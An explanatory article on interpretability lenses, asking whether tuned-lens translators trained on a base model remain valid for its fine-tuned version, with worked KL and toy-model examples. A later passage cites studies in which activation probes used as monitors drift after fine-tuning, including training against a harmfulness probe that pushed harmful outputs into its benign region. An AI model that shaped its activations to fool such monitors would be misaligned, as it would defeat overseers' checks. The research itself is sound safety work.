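# Whether tuned-lens translators trained on a base model remain valid for its fine-tuned version

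## How a lens reads a prediction from a hidden layer

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) using a stack of layers, often several dozen. A lens turns the intermediate result after any layer into a prediction, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. The tuned lens does this with a small learned map for each layer, and researchers fit those maps to one particular model.

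Developers, though, keep changing their models through fine-tuning, which is any further training of a base model. The result is an edited model, such as a chatbot or a version with a new preference. To find the layer at which the two models start to differ, a researcher can apply the base model's maps to both or fit new maps to the edited model. Reusing the old maps saves work and means that both models are read with the same maps. Whether the old maps remain valid is harder to say, partly because "valid" can mean several things, and answering the question requires knowing what the maps compute.

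### The hidden state and the output head

For each token of its input, a transformer (the architecture behind almost all current language models) carries a vector of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer. This vector is the hidden state. Each layer computes an update from it and adds the update to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

$F_\ell$ covers everything layer $\ell$ does: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the hidden state at any depth as the input embedding plus the sum of all updates up to that point, in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

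After the last layer, the output head normalises the hidden state, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, which are the model's final prediction for that input.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Now stop partway up, at layer $\ell$. Because the updates simply add, the model's final logits are

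$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big] W_U$$

and everything that the model has yet to compute sits in the sum. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, sets that sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The logit lens applies the output head to a hidden state that the head normally never receives. It needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2, but its early-layer readouts are implausible in several other model families.

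Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repaired it in two steps. Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, the model may depend on that average as a constant, and the logit lens leaves it out. So they put a learned vector $b_\ell$ in its place. The other trouble is that layers do not all encode information in the same coordinates. The documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the software library for the method, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for this, and the two together give

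$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the translator for layer $\ell$. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, each $A_\ell$ has about 16.8 million entries. The tuned lens uses the model's output head unchanged. Belrose and colleagues initialize every translator to the identity, so a tuned lens is identical to a logit lens before training.

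### KL divergence and its units

To train a translator one needs a measure of how far its readout lies from the model's endpoint. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that a vocabulary contains only the tokens "A" and "B". The base model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, while the edited model gives "A" 0.8 and "B" 0.2. With natural logarithms,

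$$D_{KL}(\text{edited} \,\|\, \text{base}) = 0.8 \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

$$D_{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{edited}) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.223$$

The order of the two distributions matters more as the difference between them grows. If the edited model gave "A" 0.99, the two values would be about 0.64 and 1.61. The divergence weights each token by its probability under the first distribution, so it grows large when the second gives almost no probability to a token that still has substantial probability under the first.

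Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give one in bits. Dividing nats by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) converts them to bits, so 0.193 nats is 0.278 bits. Belrose and colleagues also use bits per byte, for instance when they test a lens from the model LLaMA on its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna. Bits per byte is the average number of bits per token multiplied by the number of tokens per byte of text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text, gives that ratio as 0.29335 for GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. At this ratio, one nat per token is roughly 0.42 bits per byte and 0.193 nats per token is roughly 0.08, so a small number of bits per byte can represent a fairly large shift per token.

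*Parameter Golf* (2026) describes bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes that. The disagreement hardly affects comparisons between a base model and an edited model that share a tokenizer. A more relevant limit is that bits per byte averages over a body of text, so a lens may have a low average error on web pages but a large error at the single position where a model answers a question.

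### What the training loss rewards

Belrose and colleagues choose each translator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[ D_{KL}\big( \text{endpoint} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) \big) \big]$$

averaged over a sample of text. The endpoint comes first, so the heaviest penalty falls on a readout that all but excludes a token that the model may well go on to produce. The true next token of the text appears nowhere in the formula. The target is the model's own output, mistakes included, and Belrose and colleagues chose it to give the translators no incentive to extract information beyond what the model has learned.

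This loss makes a translator specific to the model it was trained on. Later layers also use information from other positions, so the hidden state at one position does not determine the endpoint. The best any map can do is return the average endpoint the model reaches from each hidden state. An affine translator (a matrix and an offset) approximates that average. The translator therefore depends on which hidden states occur at layer $\ell$ and on what the remaining layers do with them, and fine-tuning can change either.

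The loss also does not distinguish information that the later layers use from information that only correlates with the final prediction. If a model nearly always answers "A" to questions about money, a translator can lower its loss by predicting "A" from any hidden state that marks the topic as money, even at a layer where the model has not yet compared the options. Barez and colleagues object more generally that the tuned lens mainly indicates what a model is likely to predict and may hide the intermediate steps that lead to the prediction.

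### A preference, read layer by layer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to prefer option A, a guaranteed payment, to option B, a gamble with the same average payout. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses "preference" for the way a model distributes probability among equally valid answers in a given context. That definition is enough for this example, and it doesn't require the model to want anything.

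A researcher gives the base model and the edited model the same prompt. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a typical one, which lists two texts under "Option A" and "Option B", asks which the model would prefer, and requests only the letter in reply. The last token before the reply is the answer position, and its hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities of the two letters. Suppose these are, as in the KL example, 0.5 and 0.5 in the base model and 0.8 and 0.2 in the edited model, with negligible probability on all other tokens.

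*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that in a forced choice of this kind, the difference between the two letters' logits determines how they rank. At the final layer, that gap is 0 for the base model and $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, for the edited model. A lens also gives a gap at every earlier layer, so the researcher can plot one curve per model. Suppose the models have 32 layers and the curves coincide up to layer 17, then separate. This would suggest, but not prove, that fine-tuning installed the preference at layer 18.

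The algebra shows what such a curve measures. Write $u$ for the difference between the unembedding vectors of "A" and "B". Apart from the rescaling that normalisation applies, the gap at layer $\ell$ is

$$u \cdot (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = (A_\ell^\top u) \cdot h_\ell + u \cdot b_\ell$$

For this question, the lens measures how far the hidden state extends along one direction, $A_\ell^\top u$, and adds a constant. The translator sets both the direction and the constant. Two curves can separate because the hidden states differ along that direction, or because the researcher used different translators, which measure along different directions.

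The example also has a weakness that no lens can fix. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that models are biased towards particular option letters regardless of content, and that the letter with the highest first-token probability often differs from the model's full written answer. A sensible precaution is to run every pair in both orders, score the payment against the gamble instead of "A" against "B", and check the results against a sample of written answers.

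### Fidelity, comparability and causal relevance

One sense of validity is fidelity, which is how well a lens's readouts predict the endpoint of the model under study. The training loss measures this directly, and a lower divergence between readout and endpoint on held-out text means higher fidelity. To check a base-model lens for fidelity on the fine-tuned model, one computes the same divergence using the fine-tuned model's hidden states and endpoints.

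The preference example also requires comparability, meaning that its two curves differ because the hidden states differ. Reusing the base model's translators for both models nearly guarantees this, since $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are then the same for both. However, when Belrose and colleagues reuse a lens, they copy only the translators and keep the edited model's own unembedding, so if fine-tuning has altered the output head, some of the difference comes from there. Training a separate lens on each model tends to raise fidelity but reduce comparability, because differences between the translators may also contribute to the gap between the curves. Even a perfectly comparable difference may not be a difference in preference, because of lens drift, in which fine-tuning moves the hidden states so that the old direction measures something else.

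Belrose and colleagues intervened on the hidden state to test whether the model itself uses what the lens reads. They searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then repeated the search for further directions, each at right angles to those already found. To erase a direction, they set the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then erased the same directions inside the running model and measured how much its final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, directions with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the components along the ten most influential directions with those from another, randomly chosen input and checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions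 shifted the same way. Agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

That is good evidence that a tuned lens picks up features that matter to the model it was trained on. This evidence does not automatically extend to a lens reused on an edited model, or to each individual readout. *When Every Choice Is Correct* reports a counterexample involving single components, in which two replacements of attention outputs contributed about equally to the immediate readout but had different effects on the final choice.

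Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used simple linear classifiers instead of a lens and found a wider gap between reading and use. The classifiers recovered the carry digits of addition problems about equally well from two checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3, one early in post-training and one at the end. But when Dalton swapped the part of the activation that seemed to hold the carry, the model gave the answer implied by the changed carry in only 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the early checkpoint and 12.5% at the final one. Swapping whole activations at one layer never produced that answer. Dalton notes that the interventions may have missed the right place, so their failure does not prove that the model does not use the carry information.

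*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) successfully steered the model Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding a "preference vector" to the hidden states of one task's description at layer 23 and subtracting it from the other's. With a vector only 6% as long as a typical hidden state, the model chose the steered task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the vector's sign.

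## Why the untrained logit lens is unreliable in early layers

In the early and middle layers of many models, the logit lens predicts the model's final output poorly, and its errors don't reliably cancel when a researcher compares two models. It otherwise seems well suited to the preference example. It has no translators, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between reusing old ones and training new ones. It decodes each model's hidden states with that model's own output head, so it treats both models identically if fine-tuning left the head unchanged.

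### Why early hidden states do not fit the output head

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), which also includes a thought experiment about how it could fail. In it, a model makes the same predictions as GPT-2, but each layer begins by rotating the vector it receives. The rotation loses no information, but the intermediate vectors no longer line up with the unembedding matrix, so the lens returns nonsense. Ordinary training discourages this because each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer, because nothing in the training loss directly rewards it.

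Belrose and colleagues give three reasons why layers in real models don't fully share coordinates. The simplest is that the later layers' updates have a nonzero average, $m_\ell$, which the logit lens leaves out and the tuned lens approximates with its offset. The logit lens therefore tends to give tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the direction of $m_\ell$ logits that are too low on every input.

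A few dimensions of the hidden state may also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix. Dimensions this large affect every logit, because normalisation divides the whole vector by its size. They are unevenly spread across layers, so the output head may depend on a large value that an earlier hidden state lacks.

After removing the two outlier dimensions, Belrose and colleagues found that covariance changes more gradually across layers. The farther apart two layers are, the less similar their covariance matrices. This similarity also helps predict how well a translator trained on one layer works on another. The final layer often differs sharply from those just before it. Because the output head was trained on the final layer's hidden states, it may incorrectly decode directions that represented something else in earlier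 layers.

### What the logit lens returns in early layers

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues ran both lenses on the 32-layer model GPT-Neo-2.7B, using an excerpt from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need". They used an extended logit lens, which runs the model's last layer on the hidden state before applying the output head. Even so, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. They show this for a single prompt, so layer 21 is not a general threshold.

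How the lens fails in early layers depends on the model family. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, its top prediction was often the input token, the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a lens applied before the first layer would return roughly the input. After that layer, however, nostalgebraist found that the readouts "almost never look like the input". They are sometimes simple guesses about the next token and sometimes nonsense such as "Garland".

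Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. At each layer, they averaged the lens's predictions over many positions of text and computed the KL divergence between that average and the average of the model's final predictions. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, even if its individual predictions were vague. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, again with the model's last layer included. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

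The divergence between two averaged distributions cannot exceed the average divergence per token, so the logit lens's mean error at those layers was at least 4 to 5 bits per token. The base and edited models in the preference example differ by only 0.223 nats, or 0.32 bits. Because the lens's error is more than ten times larger, changes in its readout from layer to layer may reflect little more than the bias shrinking.

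The choice of lens also changes the layer at which a prediction seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst" by reading what individual components add to the hidden state. The relevant components are legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses on a related quantity, the layer after which a model's top prediction stops changing. They expected this layer to be later in Pythia 12B for examples that the model had taken longer to learn during training. With the tuned lens, the correlation between layer and learning time was positive on all 11 tasks for which they report it. The logit lens gave a higher correlation on three of these tasks. On QQP, a test of recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with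 the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that Pythia's top prediction stops changing earlier on the harder questions.

Newer models show the same late emergence. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B on five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". In all five, the logit lens's top token was never correct in layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa also trained a small neural network to correct the hidden state before it reached the output head. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," this network found the next item 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens's accuracy stayed at zero until layer 18. A trained network may work out part of the answer itself, so the 13-layer gap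 is probably an upper estimate of the logit lens's delay. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers, partly because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated.

### Whether the bias cancels between two models

If the lens distorts the base model and the edited model in the same way, the difference between their logits may partly survive. Suppose the lens omits the same vector $m_\ell$ from both models. Ignoring normalisation, the difference between their logits depends only on the difference between their hidden states, because $m_\ell$ cancels.

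KL divergence does not work this way, because it is not linear in the hidden state. Let $p_v$ be the probability of token $v$ in the base model's readout, and let $d_v$ be the amount by which the edited model's logit for $v$ exceeds the base model's. Putting the softmax into the definition of KL gives

$$D_{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{edited}) = \ln \sum_v p_v e^{d_v} - \sum_v p_v d_v$$

For small differences, this is about half the variance of $d_v$, with each token weighted by $p_v$. A bias changes $p_v$, and therefore each token's weight, even when every $d_v$ stays the same.

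The two-token example shows how large the effect can be. In each row below, the logit gap between "A" and "B" is 1.39 higher in the edited model than in the base model. The rows differ only in the bias that the two readouts share.

| Shared bias | Probability of "A", base | Probability of "A", edited | KL (base ‖ edited), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Towards "A" | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.006 |
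| Towards "B" | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.016 |

Bias can also increase a divergence. If the true readouts were the lopsided ones in the second row, a bias that pulled them towards an even split would raise the KL from 0.006 to 0.223.

In the extreme case, both readouts return the input token, which is the same for both models because they receive the same prompt. Suppose each readout gives that token a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 between "A" and "B", evenly in the base model and 80–20 in the edited one. The KL divergence between the two splits is 0.223 nats, but they carry only a hundredth of the probability, so the KL between the full readouts is about 0.002 nats. A researcher might take this as evidence that the models agree at that layer, but it mostly reflects their shared input. If the input token's probability then fell in both readouts at layer 15, the KL would rise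 there, even if the hidden states had differed in the same way since layer 5.

A tuned lens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the original tuned lenses to four open models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. The translators' training loss may also contribute, since it rewards a translator for returning something close to the model's average final prediction when the hidden state contains little information. In either case, two early readouts can agree because both are close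 to overall token frequencies.

In their multiple-choice experiments, the models brought the valid option letters into the top ranks within roughly the first half of their layers and chose between them later. In between, the top prediction kept switching, with some bias towards "A". In the preference example, a brief lead for "A" in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers whatever option A contains.

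So far the two models have shared the same bias, but fine-tuning can change what the later layers add on average. The lens then omits a different vector from each model, and the omission no longer cancels even in the logits. Changes to high-variance dimensions can also distort the lens's output, because normalisation rescales the whole hidden state according to its length. Suppose one dimension accounts for 90% of a hidden state's squared length and fine-tuning doubles its value. The vector becomes 1.92 times as long, so normalisation shrinks every other coordinate by nearly half. If the large dimension favours neither letter, a logit gap of 1.39 falls to about 0.72, although nothing related to the preference has changed.

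Subtracting the base model's result from the fine-tuned model's also doesn't help if the lens measures the wrong direction. At every layer, the logit lens measures the gap between "A" and "B" along the same vector, the difference between their unembeddings. If an early layer encodes the preference at right angles to that vector, the lens shows no gap in either model, even if the two models' preferences differ strongly.

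### Where the logit lens does better than the tuned lens

Billa mainly wanted to predict where steering works, and the untrained lens did well at this. For each prompt family, Billa picked a target answer and made a steering vector by taking the average hidden state on prompts with that answer and subtracting the average on the others. Adding this vector to the hidden states on the other prompts should make the target more likely. Billa tried every layer of Gemma-2-2B to find where the effect was largest, then checked whether lens accuracy was highest at the same layer.

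| Prompt family | Effect at the logit lens's layer, % of best | Effect at the tuned lens's layer, % of best |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100 | 8 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | −2 |
| Sequence | 100 | 47 |
| Word transformation | 99.7 | 88 |
| Geography | 0.1 | 100 |

The logit lens identified the best or nearly the best layer for four of the five families. It also identified the best layer for geography in a separate comparison that excluded the final layer. Billa argues that this is because the model decodes a steering vector through its output head without a translator, so the logit lens measures what steering depends on.

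This argument is most convincing near the end of the network, where few layers remain to transform the added vector, and the best layers were between 22 and 24. The comparison covers only one model, and some of the vectors are based on very little data, since only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the target answer. Choosing a layer for steering is also a different task from finding where two models diverge, and a logit lens that scores zero in layers 0 to 15 of both models cannot locate a difference in those layers.

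Billa also trained tuned lenses on Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and used them to investigate a strange drop in logit-lens accuracy at the last layer. On geography prompts, Qwen's last-layer accuracy was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with the tuned lens. In Gemma, the tuned lens raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but did not fix the drop at the last layer. Billa attributes the drop in Qwen to a mismatch in normalisation, and suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently.

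The drop is odd, because the logit lens should reproduce the model's final output exactly after the last layer, where no updates are missing. One possible cause is that some software libraries return the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, so a lens would normalise it twice. Comparing the last-layer readout with the model's final output would catch this error before anyone mistook it for a difference between models.

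### Directions that steer a model but cannot be read

A lens may also miss information that strongly affects what a model does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. To make one, Nadaf took the average hidden state on prompts that include solved examples of a task and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the hidden state on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model.

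In 10 of the 72 cases, steering succeeded although the logit lens failed at every layer. The lens counted as failing if its top ten tokens included the correct one on no more than 10% of the questions. In the most striking case, naming capital cities with the base version of Llama, adding a function vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, while the lens's best score on the unsteered model was 5.6%, at the last layer.

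If fine-tuning similarly causes an early shift that later layers turn into a different answer, a logit-lens comparison could place the change many layers too late. Such a shift seems to be more visible in some models than in others. Nadaf also applied the lens to the hidden states after adding the vectors. Its score never exceeded 7.8% for capitals in base Llama, but jumped from 1.2% to 91.8% for naming object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral.

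The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because steering and the lens were scored differently. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, usually up to five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the first token. At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's own prediction, so a low score there cannot be due to the layer representing information in a form the lens can't read. If a steered model answers correctly 88% of the time but the lens scores under 8% at the last layer, the model probably often gave the answer after the first token.

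Nadaf then tested whether tuning the lens would make the answers readable. Tuning slightly reduced top-ten accuracy on five of the six models, by 0.004 to 0.009 on four and by 0.001 on the fifth. The sixth showed no significant change. In this part of the study, Nadaf counted 14 combinations as steerable but unreadable, instead of 10, and 13 of them remained so after tuning.

Unlike the 2023 tuned lens, Nadaf's translators could only rescale and shift each dimension separately, so they could not undo a rotation. Nadaf also trained them to minimise the squared distance to the final hidden state instead of the KL divergence from the model's final output distribution. Squared distance gives most weight to the dimensions that vary most, and Nadaf suggests that fitting these interfered with the weaker signal about the answer. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a full tuned lens would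 recover.

Nadaf recovered some of the answers with a more flexible method, training small neural networks to predict them from the hidden states. He also trained control networks on the same hidden states with the answers shuffled. For object colours, the real networks put the right colour in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time on every model, but the controls did at least as well because there were so few colours. After accounting for the controls, the networks recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 unreadable cases. In those five, the hidden states held information about the answer in a form that the output head could not read, and an affine translator might not read it either.

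The model may also not use an answer that the logit lens can read from its hidden states, as with Dalton's carry digits. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore pairs its logit-lens scores with interventions on the hidden states.

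## How reusing or retraining a lens can create or conceal a difference

Translators fix much of what makes the logit lens unreliable, but unlike the logit lens, they require choosing whether to reuse the base model's translators on the edited model or retrain them. A reused lens can show a difference between two models that make the same prediction, or fail to show a complete reversal of preference. A retrained lens can show a large difference at a layer where the two models' hidden states are identical.

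### The three parts of a readout

A readout combines a hidden state, a translator and an output head, and the three need not come from the same model. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$R(s, t, o) = \text{softmax}\Big(\text{Norm}_o\big[A^{t}_\ell h^{s}_\ell + b^{t}_\ell\big]\, W_U^{o}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the model that produced the hidden state, $t$ is the model the translator was trained on, and $o$ is the model that supplies the output head. Each is either $B$ (base) or $E$ (edited). The base model's own tuned lens is $R(B,B,B)$, and three readouts of the edited model are useful to compare with it.

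| Readout of the edited model | Held constant | What can make it differ from $R(B,B,B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R(E,E,E)$, retrained lens | Only the training recipe | Hidden states, translators, head |
| $R(E,B,E)$, reused lens with the edited head | Translators | Hidden states, head |
| $R(E,B,B)$, reused lens with the base head | Translators and head | Hidden states |

Using only a model's own parts suits questions about one model at a time, such as how far a layer's readout is from that model's endpoint. Zhou (2026) measured this distance in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in *The Convergence Gap*. Because tuned-lens curves are only estimates, Zhou also checked the result with the logit lens and with measures that do not involve the endpoint.

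Belrose and colleagues use $R(E,B,E)$ when they transfer a lens to a fine-tuned model. Dalton compared checkpoints of Olmo-3 with a different kind of lens, the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. This lens replaces the trained translator with an average derivative. It records how much a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes the final hidden state, averaged over many prompts. Dalton applied a Jacobian lens fitted to the base model to the post-trained checkpoints, and decoded the results with each checkpoint's own head and with the base head. Dalton preferred the base head, $R(E,B,B)$, for comparing checkpoints, because using each checkpoint's own head would mix changes in the head with changes in the hidden states. Direct tests of reused lenses show that the choice of head can drastically alter the readouts.

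If fine-tuning left the head unchanged, as when a developer trains only small adapter matrices inside the layers, the two reused readouts are identical. Otherwise, the researcher should state where the head came from, including the learned scales of its normalisation. Short method descriptions can be ambiguous about what was reused. For example, *Verbalizable Representations* compares a base model with its post-trained version by "applying the J-lens identically to both". That phrase alone could mean either using one matrix for both models or running the same procedure separately on each.

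### A model with two coordinates

A small invented model is enough to show the errors. Its hidden state at some layer has only two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and it chooses between answers A and B. Let $z$ be the log-odds of A, so that

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

On the prompt of interest, the base model has $h = (1, 0)$, and its later layers and head compute $z = 2h_1$. So $z = 2$, and the probability of A is 0.88. Assume that the base translator has learned this rule exactly, so its readout is also 0.88.

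In each of the three kinds of fine-tuning below, the retrained translator also learns its model's rule exactly. The head stays the same unless noted. All divergences are KL(base readout ‖ edited readout) in nats. The example shows what can happen but is no evidence of how often it does. Real translators only approximate what the later layers do, and the chosen coefficients determine the sizes of the numbers here.

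### A shift that later layers cancel

Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to $h_1$ at this layer and later layers subtract it. On the prompt, the fine-tuned model's hidden state is $(2, 0)$. Its later layers compute $z = 2(h_1 - 1) = 2$, so it still gives A a probability of 0.88.

The reused lens still computes $2h_1$, which is now 4, so it gives A a probability of 0.98. The comparison then shows a divergence of 0.13 nats between two models with the same output. A retrained lens learns $z = 2h_1 - 2$, gives A a probability of 0.88 and shows no divergence.

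This is lens drift, and it changes what the same measurement means. In the base model, $h_1 = 2$ would lead to a 98% chance of A, but in the edited model it leads to an 88% chance.

The 0.13 nats are an error if the researcher wants to know whether the models will give different answers. But if the question is whether the models represent the prompt differently at this layer, the reused lens correctly shows a difference, because the hidden states differ by 1 along $h_1$. Nats are still a poor measure of that distance, since the same shift starting from $h = (0, 0)$ would produce 0.43 nats.

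Now suppose that the later layers don't subtract the shift. The hidden state is again $(2, 0)$ and the reused lens again shows 0.13 nats, but this time the edited model does choose A 98% of the time. The two cases differ only in what later layers do with the state, and a reused lens contains no information about the edited model's later layers.

Retraining can absorb much more than a constant shift. If fine-tuning changes every hidden state from $h$ to $Mh + v$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, and the later layers compensate, then the translator

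$$A^E = A^B M^{-1}, \qquad b^E = b^B - A^B M^{-1} v$$

reproduces the base readouts exactly. A retrained lens can therefore show no difference at all even if fine-tuning has rotated, stretched and shifted the whole space.

Work on probes suggests that such movement happens in practice. A probe is a simple classifier that detects some property from the hidden state. Like a translator, a linear probe measures along a fixed direction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map between the old and new activations restored their performance in all nine cases tested, while a rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. This is close to the algebra above, but restoring what a probe can detect doesn't show that later layers have compensated for the movement. If fine-tuning had shifted every hidden state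 towards A and the model had used the shift, realigning the states would remove a real change in preference.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a result even closer to the cancelled shift. During fine-tuning, the average score that a fixed probe gave to harmful completions crossed the probe's boundary into the benign region, although harmful and benign completions remained separable. Probes refitted during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees to track the change. The model was fine-tuned against the probe in this experiment, so ordinary fine-tuning probably causes less drift.

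Less aggressive training can still degrade fixed probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining the probes after fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to the probes for private information, while fine-tuning for safety left the probe for refusals fairly stable. The privacy result suggests a similar risk in the preference example, where the developer also trains on the property that the researcher later wants to measure.

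Refitting a probe does not always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained after refitting. The paper warns that the gap between the two probes does not separate a rotation of the hidden states from a loss of information.

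*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes that probes trained on a base model can still work on a distilled model, which is one trained on another model's outputs. It tested probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it calls the assumption behind reusing them the "preserved-representation assumption".

A translator may become inaccurate after fine-tuning even if a probe still works, because a probe only has to put each state on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a lens has to get the probabilities right. If fine-tuning rotated the state $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, the old rule would still favour A, but the probability it gives A would drop from 0.88 to 0.80.

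### A direction that the old translator ignores

Next, suppose fine-tuning leaves $h_1$ unchanged but sets $h_2$ to 1, and the edited model's later layers compute $z = 2h_1 - 4h_2$. The hidden state is $(1, 1)$, so $z = -2$. The edited model gives A a probability of 0.12, so B is now its top prediction.

The reused lens computes $2h_1 = 2$, returns 0.88 and shows no divergence. A retrained lens weights $h_2$ correctly, so it returns 0.12 and shows a divergence of 1.52 nats. Here the reused lens is wrong on either reading of the question, because both the hidden states and the predictions have changed.

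For someone studying an installed preference, a concealed difference is probably more worrying than a false one, because a flat curve gives the researcher less reason to check further. The error can also make a change appear at the wrong layer. If a later layer converts the contents of $h_2$ into a change along a direction that the base translator measures, the curves will separate only from that layer on. The researcher would then attribute the preference to that layer, although an earlier layer had already written the information that determined the choice.

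### A change that lies entirely in later layers

In the final case, the hidden state at this layer is $(1, 0)$ in both models. Fine-tuning changes only the later layers, which now compute $z = -2h_1$. The edited model again gives A a probability of 0.12.

With the base head, the reused lens applies the same function to the same inputs, so the divergence is zero for any translator. The retrained lens learns the new rule, returns 0.12, and shows a divergence of 1.52 nats at a layer where the models do not differ.

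The retrained readout correctly predicts the output, because the edited model will turn this hidden state into answer B, but it can be badly misleading about where the two models start to differ. Suppose that $h_1$ first appears after layer 10 of a 32-layer model and that fine-tuning changes only layer 25. The retrained curves can then separate at layer 10, fifteen layers before the edited model first differs from the base model.

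Retraining a lens can make a difference appear at too early a layer, because every translator is trained to predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls that objective correlational rather than causal. It found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. That finding concerns single models. When the base and fine-tuned models each have their own lens, the two lenses may skip ahead to different outputs, and the difference then appears at a layer before the computation that produces it.

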